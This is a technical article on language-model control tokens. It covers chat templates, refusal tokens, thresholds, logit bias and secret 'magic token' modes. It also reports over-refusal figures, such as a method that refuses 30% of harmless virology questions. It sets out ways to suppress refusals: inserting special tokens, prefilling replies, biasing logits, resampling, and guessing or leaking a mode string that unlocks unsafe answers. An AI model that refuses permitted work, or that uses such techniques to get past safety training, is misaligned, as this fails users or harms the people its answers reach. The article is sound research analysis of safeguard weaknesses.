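# Who can write a language model's control tokens: hosted APIs, open weights and the safety of refusals

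## What control tokens are and how they enter a model's input

A large language model is a program that takes a sequence of numbers and predicts the next one. Each number, called a token ID, stands for a token, usually a word or a piece of a word. A separate program, the tokenizer, turns text into token IDs and turns the model's output back into text. Developers also add a small set of special tokens to the vocabulary as single units. These don't stand for anything a person would normally write, but mark where a message begins, who is speaking or when the model should stop. A control token is a special token, or a fixed string that does the same job, which the developer trained the model to treat as a signal about structure or behaviour.

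Control tokens can also be used for safety. A model can learn to begin every refusal with a particular token, or to behave differently when a secret string appears in its input. The model responds to the token no matter who inserted it, so these measures are only as effective as the limits on who can insert it. A company that offers a model through an API can set those limits in its software, but there may be none for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

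### One question, from request to reply

OpenAI's documentation for gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models, is detailed enough to follow one exchange from start to finish. A user asks "What is 2 + 2?" and the model answers.

The caller's program sends a request in JSON, a text format for structured data. It contains a list of messages, here just one, with its role field set to "user" and the question in its content field. The request contains no control tokens.

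The chat template adds the control tokens. It is a rule that flattens the list of messages into one string and wraps each message in the markers the developer used in training. In the gpt-oss format, which OpenAI calls harmony, a message consists of a start marker, the role, a marker for the beginning of the content, the content, and an end marker. After the user's message, the template adds another start marker and the word "assistant" and stops there, so the model continues with an answer. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the manual for the open-source Transformers library, warns that without this opening a model may continue the user's message instead, since chat models only continue a sequence.

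The tokenizer then converts the string into IDs. OpenAI prints the IDs of the model's reply next to its text. Because the reply repeats the question, matching these IDs to the text also gives nearly all the IDs of the input.

| Piece of the input | Token IDs | Who supplied it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start marker | 200006 | Chat template |
| The word "user" | ordinary text | Chat template, from the role field |
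| Content marker | 200008 | Chat template |
| "What is 2 + 2", then a question mark | 4827, 382, 220, 17, 659, 220, 17, then the question mark | Caller |
| End marker | 200007 | Chat template |
| Start marker | 200006 | Chat template |
| The word "assistant" | 173781 | Chat template |

The model receives only the middle column.

The model's reply has 36 tokens, seven of them special. It begins with a channel marker and the word "analysis", which open 18 tokens of reasoning noting that the question is simple arithmetic. An end marker closes that message. The model then writes a start marker, the word "assistant", a channel marker, the word "final" and a content marker, followed by the eight tokens of the answer, "2 + 2 = 4." The last ID, 200002, is a stop token. When the model produces it, the software running the model ends generation and extracts the answer.

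If the user asks a follow-up question, the software sends the model an edited version of the earlier turns along with the new one. OpenAI instructs anyone building such software to drop the old reasoning and replace the stop token with an ordinary end marker. So by the second turn, the serving stack assembles even the assistant's earlier words into the model's input. (The serving stack is everything between the caller and the model: request parser, chat template, tokenizer, decoder and filters.) A customer who uses gpt-oss through a provider never sees this formatting, because the provider handles it.

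None of these markers is standard across the industry. Hugging Face cites two chat models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, that started from the same base model but use different markers, and whose performance drops sharply with the wrong ones. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) compares models from several families and reports entirely different token sequences for the same logical role. An auditor therefore has to compile a new list of control tokens for each model. The auditor can start with the tokenizer, because the Transformers library stores the chat template there, according to Hugging Face's *Advanced Usage and Customizing Your Chat Templates*.

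### Structural tokens and safety-relevant tokens

All the markers in the arithmetic example are structural tokens, which mark who is speaking and where a turn begins and ends. They also determine whose instructions take priority. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public account of how its models should behave (OpenAI, 2025), ranks system messages above developer messages and developer messages above user messages, and by default gives assistant and tool messages no authority. In the token sequence, a role is the word that follows a start marker, so anyone who can write that marker can choose the rank of the text after it.

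A safety-relevant token is a control token whose presence or absence changes whether the model refuses, or what harmful content it will produce. The clearest examples are refusal tokens, which begin a refusal, and mode tokens, which switch a model between trained behaviours. Structural tokens can also be safety-relevant. The gpt-oss channel marker separates reasoning from the final answer, and OpenAI warns that it did not train the reasoning to the same safety standards as the answer and tells hosts not to show it to users. The choice of channel therefore affects what the text may contain. A token's name doesn't show whether it is safety-relevant, so the developer has to know what behaviour training attached to each token and then measure the effect.

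The model is supposed to write some control tokens itself, including stop tokens and the token that requests a tool call. The operator, meaning whoever runs the serving stack, is supposed to write the tokens that open system, developer and user messages. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), the application always sets a message's role and settings, the model generates the content and the signal that ends its turn, and either can set the recipient. The document also shows a JSON message beside a possible rendering in which special tokens separate the fields.

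The division is less clear for individual tokens. In the arithmetic reply, the model wrote a start marker and the word "assistant" between its reasoning and its answer. Both the template and the model can therefore legitimately write the start marker, ID 200006, and a host that banned it from the output would break the format. The host can instead check the word that follows. The design assigns refusal tokens to the model and mode tokens to the operator, so a caller who writes either kind departs from the design.

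### From control codes to chat markup

The technique is older than the chatbots that now depend on it. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, described a model of 1.63 billion parameters that they trained at Salesforce Research on 140 GB of text, with a label at the front of every training sequence. They called the label a control code, and in most cases it named the kind of source: Wikipedia, Books, Horror, Reviews. An ordinary language model learns the probability of each token given the tokens before it. CTRL learned the same thing with the code *c* added to the condition:

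p(x | c) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎, c)

Here x is the whole text, xᵢ is its i-th token, and x₍<ᵢ₎ is everything before that token. After training, changing the code changed the text the model wrote. It continued the opening "A knife" as a horror scene under one code and as a product review with a rating of 4.0 under another. A few codes made the model perform specific tasks, such as translation or question answering.

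Keskar and colleagues wanted users to write these codes, because the purpose of the work was to give people control over the model's output. They released the full model with the paper, and their method did not depend on restricting who could use the codes.

In March 2023 OpenAI opened the model behind ChatGPT to outside programmers. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* explained that they would send a list of messages, which the model would still receive as a sequence of tokens in a new format called Chat Markup Language, or ChatML. Some callers worked with the markup directly. Microsoft, which offered the same model to its own customers, advised those using ChatML to supply the end-of-message token as a stop sequence.

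Mistral, another model developer, first used ordinary strings as markers. According to its *Control Tokens*, the company's first tokenizer treated them like any other text, splitting each into perhaps three tokens, and a user could type one into a message and break the template. Every later Mistral tokenizer uses dedicated IDs, which the company says no typed text can produce. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) applies the same idea to a richer markup that separates instructions from data, with delimiters in a part of the vocabulary that ordinary text cannot produce. Over seven years, control tokens changed from inputs that everyone was meant to use into markers that callers are supposed to be unable to write.

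### Why the input holds no record of origin

Dedicated IDs keep a caller's typing apart from the operator's markers only for as long as nobody else can produce the IDs. Once an ID is in the sequence, nothing attached to it shows where it came from. Keskar and colleagues spell out the relevant arithmetic for CTRL, which follows the original Transformer design. Each token enters the network as a vector, and that vector is the sum of two terms:

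vᵢ = E(tᵢ) + P(i)

E(tᵢ) depends on which token it is and P(i) on its position, and no third term records who wrote it. Later models often encode position differently, but the standard design still doesn't encode authorship. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on how developers train chat models, describes the output of a chat template as "a single flat token sequence". If two requests arrive as the same IDs in the same order, the model computes the same probabilities for the reply, even if the template inserted the start marker in one and an attacker wrote it in the other.

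Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares this with the old telephone network, which carried control commands and voices on the same line until AT&T redesigned its switches. The new system, which became a standard in the 1980s, sent commands through a separate channel, so callers could no longer issue them by whistling into the phone. Language models have had no such redesign. Dedicated token IDs are more like tones that callers cannot whistle, because control tokens still travel in the same sequence as the rest of the input.

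In an SQL injection attack, text typed into a form runs as a database command. Security writers seem to disagree about how far this comparison helps with language models because they are discussing different stages. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, relays a warning from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that tokenizers which recognise special tokens in typed text create an equivalent vulnerability. That vulnerability has a clean fix, which is to encode untrusted text as ordinary tokens only. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, concerns the model itself, where no such fix exists. The centre argues that inside a model there is "only ever 'next token'", so the complete fix that databases have may never arrive.

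Some evidence suggests that the model stage is weak even when every ID is in its proper place. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) notes that a very small network could track roles correctly by looking up the token after each start marker. Training doesn't guarantee that a model will learn this rule, because other cues work just as well on ordinary conversations and fail only on unusual or hostile ones. The paper reports that frontier models are highly susceptible to text that poses as a different role. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) found, across four model architectures, that writing style influenced the role a model perceived more than the tags did. Any safeguard built on control tokens has to keep callers from writing them, but that is probably not enough to make it reliable.

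### Three ways in and three parties

An ID can reach the input sequence by three routes.

1. The tokenizer recognises a special token in typed text. Willison shows this with Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. Under the tokenizer's default setting, the characters of its assistant marker become the single reserved ID 32001. With one option changed, the same characters become six ordinary tokens with no special meaning.
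2. A field in the API request causes the server to insert it. The role field in the arithmetic example did exactly this, since the caller wrote "user" in JSON and the template wrote the markers. OpenAI lets its customers send "assistant" messages that the model never produced. In Hugging Face's text-generation pipeline, a request that ends on an assistant message counts by default as a prefill, the beginning of a reply for the model to continue.
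3. Someone running the model writes it directly. The function that generates text takes a list of integers, and a person who controls the machine can put any integer in the list. No tokenizer setting or request parser stands in the way.

Who can use which route depends on their place in the chain. The developer trains the model, and so decides which control tokens exist and what each of them does. The host runs the model and its serving stack. The caller sends requests, which often carry other people's words too: an end user's message, a web page, the output of a tool. (OpenAI's Model Spec uses "developer" for a customer of its API, who in these terms is a caller.)

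One organisation can fill two of these roles. OpenAI is both developer and host for the models on its own API, so it can decide what its server will accept. It also developed gpt-oss, but whoever downloads the weights can host that model, and OpenAI can only advise them. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* explains how to check whether a provider has set the model up correctly. A person who runs gpt-oss on a home computer is both host and caller, and can use all three routes. For any control token, the questions are which of these parties can write it and what happens to a safeguard if its developer assumed that fewer of them could.

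## Refusal tokens: what happens when someone other than the model writes them

Operators differ in how often they want a model to refuse. The usual way to accommodate them is to train several models, each on a different proportion of refusals. *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) proposed adjusting a single trained model instead. In the training data, every refusal begins with a refusal token and every answer with a respond token. The trained model first writes one of these tokens, then a reply that usually matches it.

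### The threshold rule

Once the model has read a question x, it assigns a probability to every token that could start the reply. Call the probability of the refusal token p(refuse | x). The operator picks a threshold T between 0 and 1, and the serving stack starts the reply with the refusal token if

p(refuse | x) > T

and with the respond token if not. The model then continues from whichever token it has been given. A low T produces more refusals and a high T produces fewer.

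Choosing T takes little computation, as noted in *Do Stop Me Now* (2025), a later paper on spotting refusals from the first generated token. The operator runs the model for one step on each test question, records the probability, and compares any number of thresholds without generating a full reply.

Suppose T is 0.1 and the model gives the refusal token a probability of 0.2. Without the rule, the model would open with the respond token about four times in five. With it, the refusal token is written every time. So even in normal use, the operator's software sometimes writes a token that the model probably wouldn't have written. Calibration only works if the model then refuses, and a caller who writes the respond token likewise relies on the model following the token it's given.

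Jain and colleagues also trained a version with five refusal tokens, one for each category in CoCoNot, a benchmark of questions that a model should decline. *From Refusal Tokens to Refusal Control* (Alagharu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) lists the categories as incomplete, indeterminate, unsupported and humanizing requests, and requests with safety concerns. An incomplete request, for example, lacks details the model needs, and a humanizing one might ask about personal experiences that a model can't truthfully claim. With separate tokens, an operator can make the model more willing to discuss matters of opinion without changing its refusals of dangerous requests.

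### Results on CoCoNot and on harder requests

The main experiments used Meta's Llama 3 8B, an eight-billion-parameter model. The CoCoNot test set has 1,000 questions the model should refuse and 379 it should answer. The 379 are harmless but resemble the others, so a model can't do well by reacting to alarming words. Jain and colleagues found that similar borderline examples were also important in training, because they taught the model when to switch between the two tokens.

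They scored the results with F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's refusals that were right) and recall (the share of the questions needing refusal that it refused):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Training with the refusal token raised F1 from 0.918 to 0.940, and the token helped even without threshold tuning. With the category tokens, tuning the thresholds raised F1 from 0.935 to 0.946. These gains are modest, but the useful range of F1 is narrow here, because a model that refused all 1,379 questions would score 0.841 if refusals count as the positive class.

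Four of the five categories have little to do with danger, so this score doesn't measure how the model handles harmful requests. In wider tests by Alagharu and colleagues, the version with category tokens refused 94.0% of the CoCoNot questions that call for refusal and 94.2% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, another benchmark. It refused only 20.5% of the adversarially phrased harmful requests in the WildJailbreak benchmark, while Llama 3 8B Instruct, Meta's own chat version, refused 77.4%.

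The comparison doesn't isolate the token's effect, because the two models were trained differently from the base model onwards and Meta's may have been trained on more hostile phrasing. Still, the wording of requests like these was often enough to keep the model from refusing, without the caller writing any control token.

### What writing the token removes

When the model chooses its own opening, the probability that it answers question x is a sum over the two tokens it could choose:

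p(answer | x) = p(refuse | x) · p(answer | x, refuse) + p(respond | x) · p(answer | x, respond)

The first factor in each product is the model's choice of token, and the second is how the reply turns out once that token is in place. (The formula ignores the small chance that the reply starts with something else.) If someone else writes the respond token, the choice disappears, and what remains is

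p(answer | x, respond)

When someone other than the model writes the respond token, p(refuse | x) no longer affects whether the model refuses, however high it is. Any remaining protection comes from the model's tendency to refuse even after a respond token.

Jain and colleagues counted how often the text matched the token. After a refusal token, the model refused 1,019 times and answered 29 times, a 97.2% match. After a respond token, it answered 277 times and refused 46 times, an 85.8% match.

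It is tempting to put these rates into the formula. For a question where the model gives the refusal token a probability of 0.95, the chance of an answer would be

0.95 × 0.028 + 0.05 × 0.858 ≈ 0.07

and if a caller wrote the respond token it would jump to about 0.86. The 7% is a reasonable illustration, but the 86% isn't an estimate of what an attacker would achieve. The model chose those respond tokens itself, mostly, one would expect, on questions that looked harmless to it. An attacker would write the token on questions where the model would have chosen to refuse. The counts contain no such cases, and the rate of answers there could be a good deal lower.

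Moving a threshold can improve the replies only if the text follows the overridden token at least some of the time. The gain from 0.935 to 0.946 is therefore indirect evidence that overriding works on questions near the boundary between answering and refusing. It doesn't show whether overriding works on plainly dangerous requests.

### How far the text follows a forced token

To measure this directly, researchers would write the respond token for each of a set of harmful requests and count how many the model answers. The closest published test seems to be much smaller. Alagharu and colleagues tested whether raising the respond token's score would be enough to stop the model from refusing harmless questions. On the one prompt they show, the model wrote the respond token but still refused. They argue that the adjustment changes only the first token and leaves the model's internal representation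 of the request unchanged.

One harmless prompt can't show how often this happens, but the result shows that the token alone doesn't determine whether the model refuses. It is also consistent with the 46 refusals that Jain and colleagues counted after respond tokens the model had chosen itself.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) offers a possible explanation from ordinary chat models. It examined the tokens that the chat template places between the user's message and the model's reply. At the message's last token, the model's internal states group by whether the request is harmful, but at the last template token they group by whether the model will refuse. Without the template tokens, refusals of harmful instructions fell from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama 3 8B Instruct, and from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2 7B Chat. These models therefore seem to form much of the refusal before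 the reply begins. A respond token written at the start of the reply comes after that, and the model can still use the earlier states when it writes the next word. This would explain the result on Alagharu and colleagues' prompt, but nobody has shown that it is what happened there.

There is also evidence that the opening of a reply can matter a great deal even in models without refusal tokens, which still tend to announce a refusal in their first word. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) used questions about hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity, and found that the word "I" opens the large majority of Llama 3.1 8B's refusals and almost none of its compliant answers. Refusal weakens when the reply has to be a multiple-choice letter, which occupies the position where the refusal would normally start. The internal pattern behind this appears in all three subjects,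 although the models' usual refusal rates differ widely between them, so the paper attributes it to the format of the question.

The largest effect comes from a model with no chat training. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) gave a base model of the Olmo family different opening tokens and measured its replies to unsafe requests. With one opening, 42.4% of the replies were harmful, compared with 0.2% for another opening that a reader would hardly tell apart from it. Because someone other than the model wrote the opening and the requests were unsafe, this is closer to the missing experiment than the agreement counts are. However, the model had never learned to refuse the way a chat model does, and it may have been easier to steer toward either harmful or safe replies. The results suggest that a forced opening can have anything from almost no effect to a very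 large one, depending on the model and its training.

A refusal token also doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a coding model, on harmful data and gave it 110 harmful requests. On 68 of them, the model's initial probability of refusing was between 0.6 and 0.9, yet 52 of those replies went on to harmful content. In the band from 0.3 to 0.6, nine of ten replies began with a refusal and then turned harmful. Jain and colleagues saw only 29 answers after 1,048 refusal tokens, but their model hadn't been fine-tuned on harmful data. A model learns to follow a refusing start with a refusing reply, and further training can undo that. A host that checks only the first token would count many of those 52 replies as safe.

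### Controlling the token with a number

A caller can also influence the choice without writing the token. Before sampling, a model has a score, or logit, for each token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. A logit bias adds a number b to one of the scores. Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, give the formula for a bias on a single special token. Applied to a refusal token with score z, and with S standing for the sum of the exponentials of all the other scores, it changes the probability from

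p = eᶻ / (eᶻ + S)

to

p′ = eᶻ⁺ᵇ / (eᶻ⁺ᵇ + S)

Dividing the top and bottom by eᶻ + S gives the new probability in terms of the old one:

p′ = p eᵇ / (1 − p + p eᵇ)

A bias of b multiplies the odds of refusal, p / (1 − p), by eᵇ. A bias of +4 multiplies them by about 55, which raises a 5% chance of the refusal token to about 74%. A bias of −4 divides them by the same amount.

| Original probability of the refusal token | Bias of −8 | Bias of −4 | Bias of +4 |
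| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | under 0.01% | 0.1% | 74% |
| 50% | 0.03% | 1.8% | 98% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 26% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 3.2% | 64% | 99.98% |

With a bias of −4 on the refusal token, a model that was 99% likely to open with that token still does so about two times in three. At −8 it almost never does. When nearly all the probability lies on the refusal and respond tokens, adding 8 to the respond token has the same effect as subtracting 8 from the refusal token, so a host that blocks biases on only one of them doesn't stop callers from suppressing refusals.

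When each refusal category has its own token, a bias that suppresses only the safety token spreads its probability among all the remaining tokens, including the other four refusal tokens, in proportion to what they already had. A model that gave 90% to the safety token, 5% to the other categories combined and 5% to the respond token would then be equally likely to refuse for another reason or to answer. The separate tokens therefore offer some accidental protection, but only against someone who doesn't think to suppress all five.

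A bias and a threshold are two forms of the same control. If the serving stack simply takes the more probable of the two tokens, the refusal token wins when p′ is above one half, which happens when

p > 1 / (1 + eᵇ)

The right-hand side is the threshold T. A bias of +4 is equivalent to a threshold of 0.018, and a bias of −4 to a threshold of 0.982. Whoever sets the threshold or the bias can therefore choose which token appears for any question. The host keeps this control if it compares the model's original probability with T and ignores any bias the caller requests. If it applies the caller's bias first, the caller can in effect change the threshold.

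Some hosts may not use a threshold at all and let the model sample its first token like any other. A caller who can't write the control tokens can then try to avoid a refusal by repeating the question. If a model opens with the refusal token 95% of the time, a caller who sends the same question 16 times, the number of attempts Xhonneux and colleagues allow in their repeated-sampling attack, has a 56% chance of getting at least one response that opens with something else. A fixed threshold prevents this, because the same question with the same probability always gets the same token.

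### "API users should not have access": what the answer assumes

Jain and colleagues warned that a user might place the respond token at the start of the reply, and said that API users should not have access to that token.

This is a sensible answer for a model on a hosted API, but the host has to do more than remove the token from typed messages. It also has to stop callers from writing the beginning of the reply or setting a bias on either token, and some API settings allow these things for unrelated reasons. The software has to enforce all these restrictions while still letting the operator use the token every day. The restrictions also conflict somewhat with the method's purpose, which is to let one model serve people who want different refusal rates. A company might well offer that choice to its customers as a setting, and a customer who can change the threshold for safety refusals doesn't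 need to write the respond token to avoid them.

Xhonneux and colleagues set out what such a host must control. They train a model to produce a special token, called a red flag, at any point in its reply where the text is harmful or about to become so. They assume that users reach the model through a website or an API, with no access to the weights, and that the provider can examine the scores and filter out special tokens before anything reaches the user. In a more permissive version, users may supply the start of the reply and see the scores of non-special tokens, but not the red flag's score.

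In their design, the provider reads the red flag token's probability at each position, including those the caller filled in, instead of waiting for the model to write the token. It treats the reply as flagged once that probability passes a threshold of 0.001 or 0.01, depending on the model. On 159 harmful test requests across three small open-weight models, a refusal or a flag caught nearly all the attacks that supplied an affirmative opening or sampled repeatedly. A caller can take the place of a refusal token, which appears only once, by writing the start of the reply, but the caller's text doesn't replace the red flag's probability because the provider measures it directly.

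The authors expect the original refusal token to do no better against such attacks than ordinary safety training, because it appears only before refusals and so never marks a harmful reply. They tested only an adapted version, which puts the red flag at the start of harmful replies. This version held up about as well when the caller supplied the opening, but separated harmful from harmless requests much less well after an attacker had fine-tuned the model.

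All of this requires a host between the model and the person reading the reply. Xhonneux and colleagues say that their method doesn't apply when users hold the weights, since users can then use a harmful reply whether or not it carries a flag. Jain and colleagues' answer has the same limit. Users who download a model run the software that sets the threshold, so they can change it, and no API can withhold the respond token from them.

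## Tokens that switch a model between trained behaviours

A caller who forces the respond token may still get a refusal, because refusal-token training isn't meant to teach the model to give harmful answers after that token. Mode tokens, which the operator writes to select one of several trained behaviours, can remove this protection. If the developer has deliberately trained an unsafe behaviour, anyone who can write its token can trigger it.

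### Labels for good and bad text

CTRL's labels mostly named the source of a text. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, labelled its quality instead. They wanted a model to learn from the offensive text in its training data without imitating it. They split each document into sentences or lines, scored every segment x with a reward function R, and placed a control token c in front of it:

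c = good if R(x) ≥ t, and bad if R(x) < t

Here t is a threshold. To produce text, they wrote the good token and let the model continue, sampling from p(x | good). This is usually called conditional training.

The models were small, with 124 million parameters. A classifier estimated how likely each of 4,096 generated samples was to be toxic, and the average estimate fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011 with conditional training.

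The offensive text stays in the training data, though, so the model also learns p(x | bad). A caller who can write the bad token would presumably get text like the segments that the classifier scored poorly. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), which covers the same experiments, describes a partial safeguard for the tasks on toxicity and personal information. The decoder sets the probability of both tokens to zero, so the model can't write either label partway through its output, but a bad token in the input would still affect what it writes.

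Who can write these tokens matters little when the model is tiny and can do nothing worse than write rude sentences, but it matters more when a developer deliberately trains the bad behaviour into a model and intends to use it.

### Three behaviours and three secret strings

In *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training*, Si, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a model that uses tokens to switch between trained behaviours. They wanted it to replace the separate models a company might keep for the public, for cautious settings and for red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses).

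They started from Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters. For each risky prompt, they instructed the model to write three answers at once: a positive answer that is lawful and constructive, a negative answer that ignores all safety constraints, and a rejective answer that declines. A safety policy in the instructions defined the risks, following American norms for the English prompts and Chinese regulation for the Chinese ones. This gave 10,977 answers of each kind in English and 16,521 in Chinese.

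They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on its own answers, mixed with ordinary conversations. The training loss is the standard one, with the behaviour b added to the condition:

L = −Σ log p(y | x, b)

The same question x appears with three conflicting answers y. Only b shows which answer is right, so the model has to learn to rely on b.

In the model's input, b is a short random string, which Si and colleagues call a magic token, in the system prompt. The operator's server inserts it, and end users never see it. A public assistant would run with the positive string, and an internal red team would use the negative one. If a filter flagged a request as risky, the server could insert the rejective string.

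The method doesn't add these strings to the vocabulary, so the tokenizer presumably splits them into ordinary pieces. Unlike Mistral's dedicated IDs, a magic string can be typed by anyone who knows it. The negative mode is protected because outsiders don't know its string, and perhaps also because the model learned to respond to it in the system prompt.

Si and colleagues measured how well the strings work on a model trained only on the English data, using their own classifier to sort the answers. The table gives averages over five English test sets.

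| String in the system prompt | Constructive and safe | Refusal | Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 95.8% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Rejective | 11.4% | 88.6% | 0.0% |
| Negative | 31.8% | 0.4% | 67.8% |

The 67.8% average somewhat understates how often the negative string leads to unsafe answers to dangerous requests, because one of the five test sets, XSTest, includes 250 harmless prompts among its 450. Half of the answers to the whole set were unsafe, compared with 71% of the answers to its 200 unsafe prompts. Using the 71% for XSTest raises the five-set average to 72%. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, 87% of the answers were unsafe with the negative string and none were with the positive one.

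Si and colleagues describe the negative mode as sensitive to context, because most of its safe answers on XSTest came on harmless prompts. But their figures also imply that it answered about a third of the harmless prompts unsafely. Half of its 450 answers, or 225, were unsafe. Unsafe answers to 71% of the 200 harmful prompts account for only 142 of these, so the other 83 must have been answers to the 250 harmless prompts.

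### Wrong strings, missing strings and the real one

Si and colleagues tested misuse with a different model, trained on both languages, and a different score. An unsafe answer gets 0 points, a refusal 1 and a constructive safe answer 2, with the total rescaled so that 100 is perfect. The English average was 97.45 with the positive string, 93.97 with no system prompt and 90.83 with a random string instead of the real one.

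These aren't percentages of safe answers, but they do limit how many answers can have been unsafe. An unsafe answer costs its full value and a refusal costs half, so

100 − score = (% unsafe) + ½ (% refusals)

and the unsafe share can't be larger than the shortfall. It was therefore at most 2.6% with the positive string, 6.0% with none and 9.2% with a random one. So a caller who guesses wrongly, or gets the system prompt removed, gains rather little.

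Si and colleagues say this is because the model falls back on the caution it inherited from Qwen3-8B. That can't be the whole explanation, because the original Qwen3-8B scored only 78.29 on the same tests, so fine-tuning must have made the default behaviour safer as well. A random string also did worse than no string at all, in both Chinese and English, so an unknown string seems to have an effect of its own.

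Si and colleagues did not test a caller who holds the real negative string. If such a caller can write the system prompt, 67.8% is probably a fair estimate, since the model would receive the same input as in the experiment. If the caller can write only user messages, it is unknown whether the model would obey the negative string when the system prompt contains the positive one. Si and colleagues say that their design keeps callers from triggering the negative mode through prompt injection, but they report no experiment that tests this, and the claim seems to depend on the string staying secret.

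A caller who succeeded would also end up with a worse model than the one Si and colleagues started from. By the same arithmetic, the original Qwen3-8B gave unsafe answers to at most 21.7% of the English prompts, against 67.8% for the negative mode. (The two numbers come from the same test sets, and apparently from the same classifier.)

Si and colleagues also offer a measure of how far apart the modes are, which they call the Safety Alignment Margin. They take the model's scores for the first token of each answer and group the answers by type. For each answer, a is its average distance to others of its own type and b its average distance to the nearest other type. The margin is the average of

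(b − a) / max(a, b)

which runs from −1 to 1. The fine-tuned model reached 0.131, against 0.033 for Qwen3-8B. They present this as evidence of robustness. What it measures more directly is how strongly the strings steer the opening of a reply, and a string that steers strongly does so for anyone who has it.

Si and colleagues withheld this model because of its negative mode. They instead published a variant, TinyR1-S-8B, that disables the negative mode, keeps the other two and adds a more permissive one, called adhere, for general assistance. The variant's modes were still not all safe. In a separate evaluation, three open-source classifiers voted on each answer and rated 96.7% of the variant's answers safe in positive mode. In adhere mode the rate was 62.4%, lower than the original Qwen3-8B's 70.8%. On WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts, the rate in adhere mode was 30.0%.

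Some of the same researchers later objected, in *Beyond Static Alignment* (Si, Sun and colleagues, 2026), that a magic token sets one mode for everything a deployment does, while a medical chatbot should discuss drugs freely and still refuse to help make weapons. Their newer model, PACT, first checks each request against a fixed list of critical risks, and only then applies a policy that the customer can edit. They trained it to refuse requests that fall under the list even when the customer's policy permits them. On their own test set, with permissive policies, 99.4% of its answers to such requests were safe. On CoSApien, a set of 200 queries of which probably only a dozen or so fell under the list, the rate was 83.3%. The customer's setting therefore no longer controls everything, though the limit is itself a trained behaviour and can fail.

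### Guessing the string or leaking it

The example strings that Si and colleagues give have eight characters, drawn from the 26 lowercase letters and ten digits. If every character is random, the number of possible strings is

36⁸ = 2,821,109,907,456

or about 2.8 trillion. A caller who tried a million different strings a day for a year would have a chance of about

365,000,000 / 2,821,109,907,456 ≈ 0.013%

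of hitting the negative one, and a host would surely notice the traffic.

Suppose that the chance of the string leaking in a given year is 1%. That number is invented, but it would have to be more than 70 times too high for a successful guess to be likelier than a leak. The string is stored in server configuration and quite possibly in request logs. Everyone on the red team uses the negative mode, and some of them will know how to turn it on. The string is also in the system prompt sent with every request, which a model can sometimes be induced to repeat. Si and colleagues printed an example string for each mode in their paper, so an operator who deployed those strings would be using ones that are already public.

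Lengthening the string to sixteen characters would square the number of possibilities, making it harder to guess but no less likely to leak. After a leak, the operator can't change the string as easily as a password, because the model learned that particular string in training.

The calculation assumes that only an exact match works, which nobody has checked. If the tokenizer splits the string into several pieces, the model may have learned to respond to some of them more than to others. A string close to the real one might then partly activate the mode, and there would be fewer than 2.8 trillion strings worth guessing. The random strings in the experiment don't rule this out, because they would rarely match the real string in more than one or two positions.

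### Marking hazardous knowledge with a token

Si and colleagues trained an unsafe mode to use it, whereas Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, trained one to make the model's refusals more precise. Their method, Token Inoculation, is meant for fields like virology, where the facts behind a vaccine may also help someone who wants to cause an outbreak. A model trained only to refuse dangerous questions in such a field tends to refuse related harmless ones too.

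The name comes from inoculation prompting, an earlier technique in which developers use an explicit instruction to elicit a bad behaviour during training. The model learns to associate the behaviour with the instruction and mostly doesn't show it later without the instruction. Lee and colleagues use a special token as the instruction and train in two stages.

In the first stage, they continue pretraining on a collection of biology papers and put the token in front of the hazardous sentences. To choose these, they compute an embedding of each sentence, a vector that represents its meaning. They average the embeddings of sentences about laboratory manipulation and of sentences about clinical medicine, and take the direction from the clinical average to the other one, which gives a vector a. The hazard score of a sentence with embedding e is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

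h = (e · a) / (|e| |a|)

A sentence gets the token if h is above 0.15, which marks 40.5% of the sentences in the collection. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this measure is crude and mostly responds to wording.

In the second stage, they fine-tune the model on 2,000 hazardous questions, each followed directly by the token and then the hazardous answer. For 500 of these questions, they add a version without the token in which the model refuses. They leave the token out of the loss in both stages, so the model never learns to write it. In normal use, nobody writes the token and the model refuses.

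The main tests used Qwen2.5-14B and WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice benchmark used as a proxy for hazardous biological knowledge. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options because refusals don't count as correct answers. Combined accuracy on three harmless parts of MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. A model trained on the refusals without the hazardous answers dropped to 1.9% on WMDP-Bio, but its accuracy on MMLU also fell to 47.9%.

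RMU, a method that tries to erase the hazardous knowledge, came closer, with 22.9% and 72.7%. The difference was clearer when the models wrote out their answers. RMU's model hardly ever refused and mostly gave wrong answers, but at least one of three judging models flagged usable hazardous detail in 13.8% of its responses, compared with 6.9% for Token Inoculation. However, Token Inoculation refused 30.1% of the harmless virology questions in this format, while RMU refused none.

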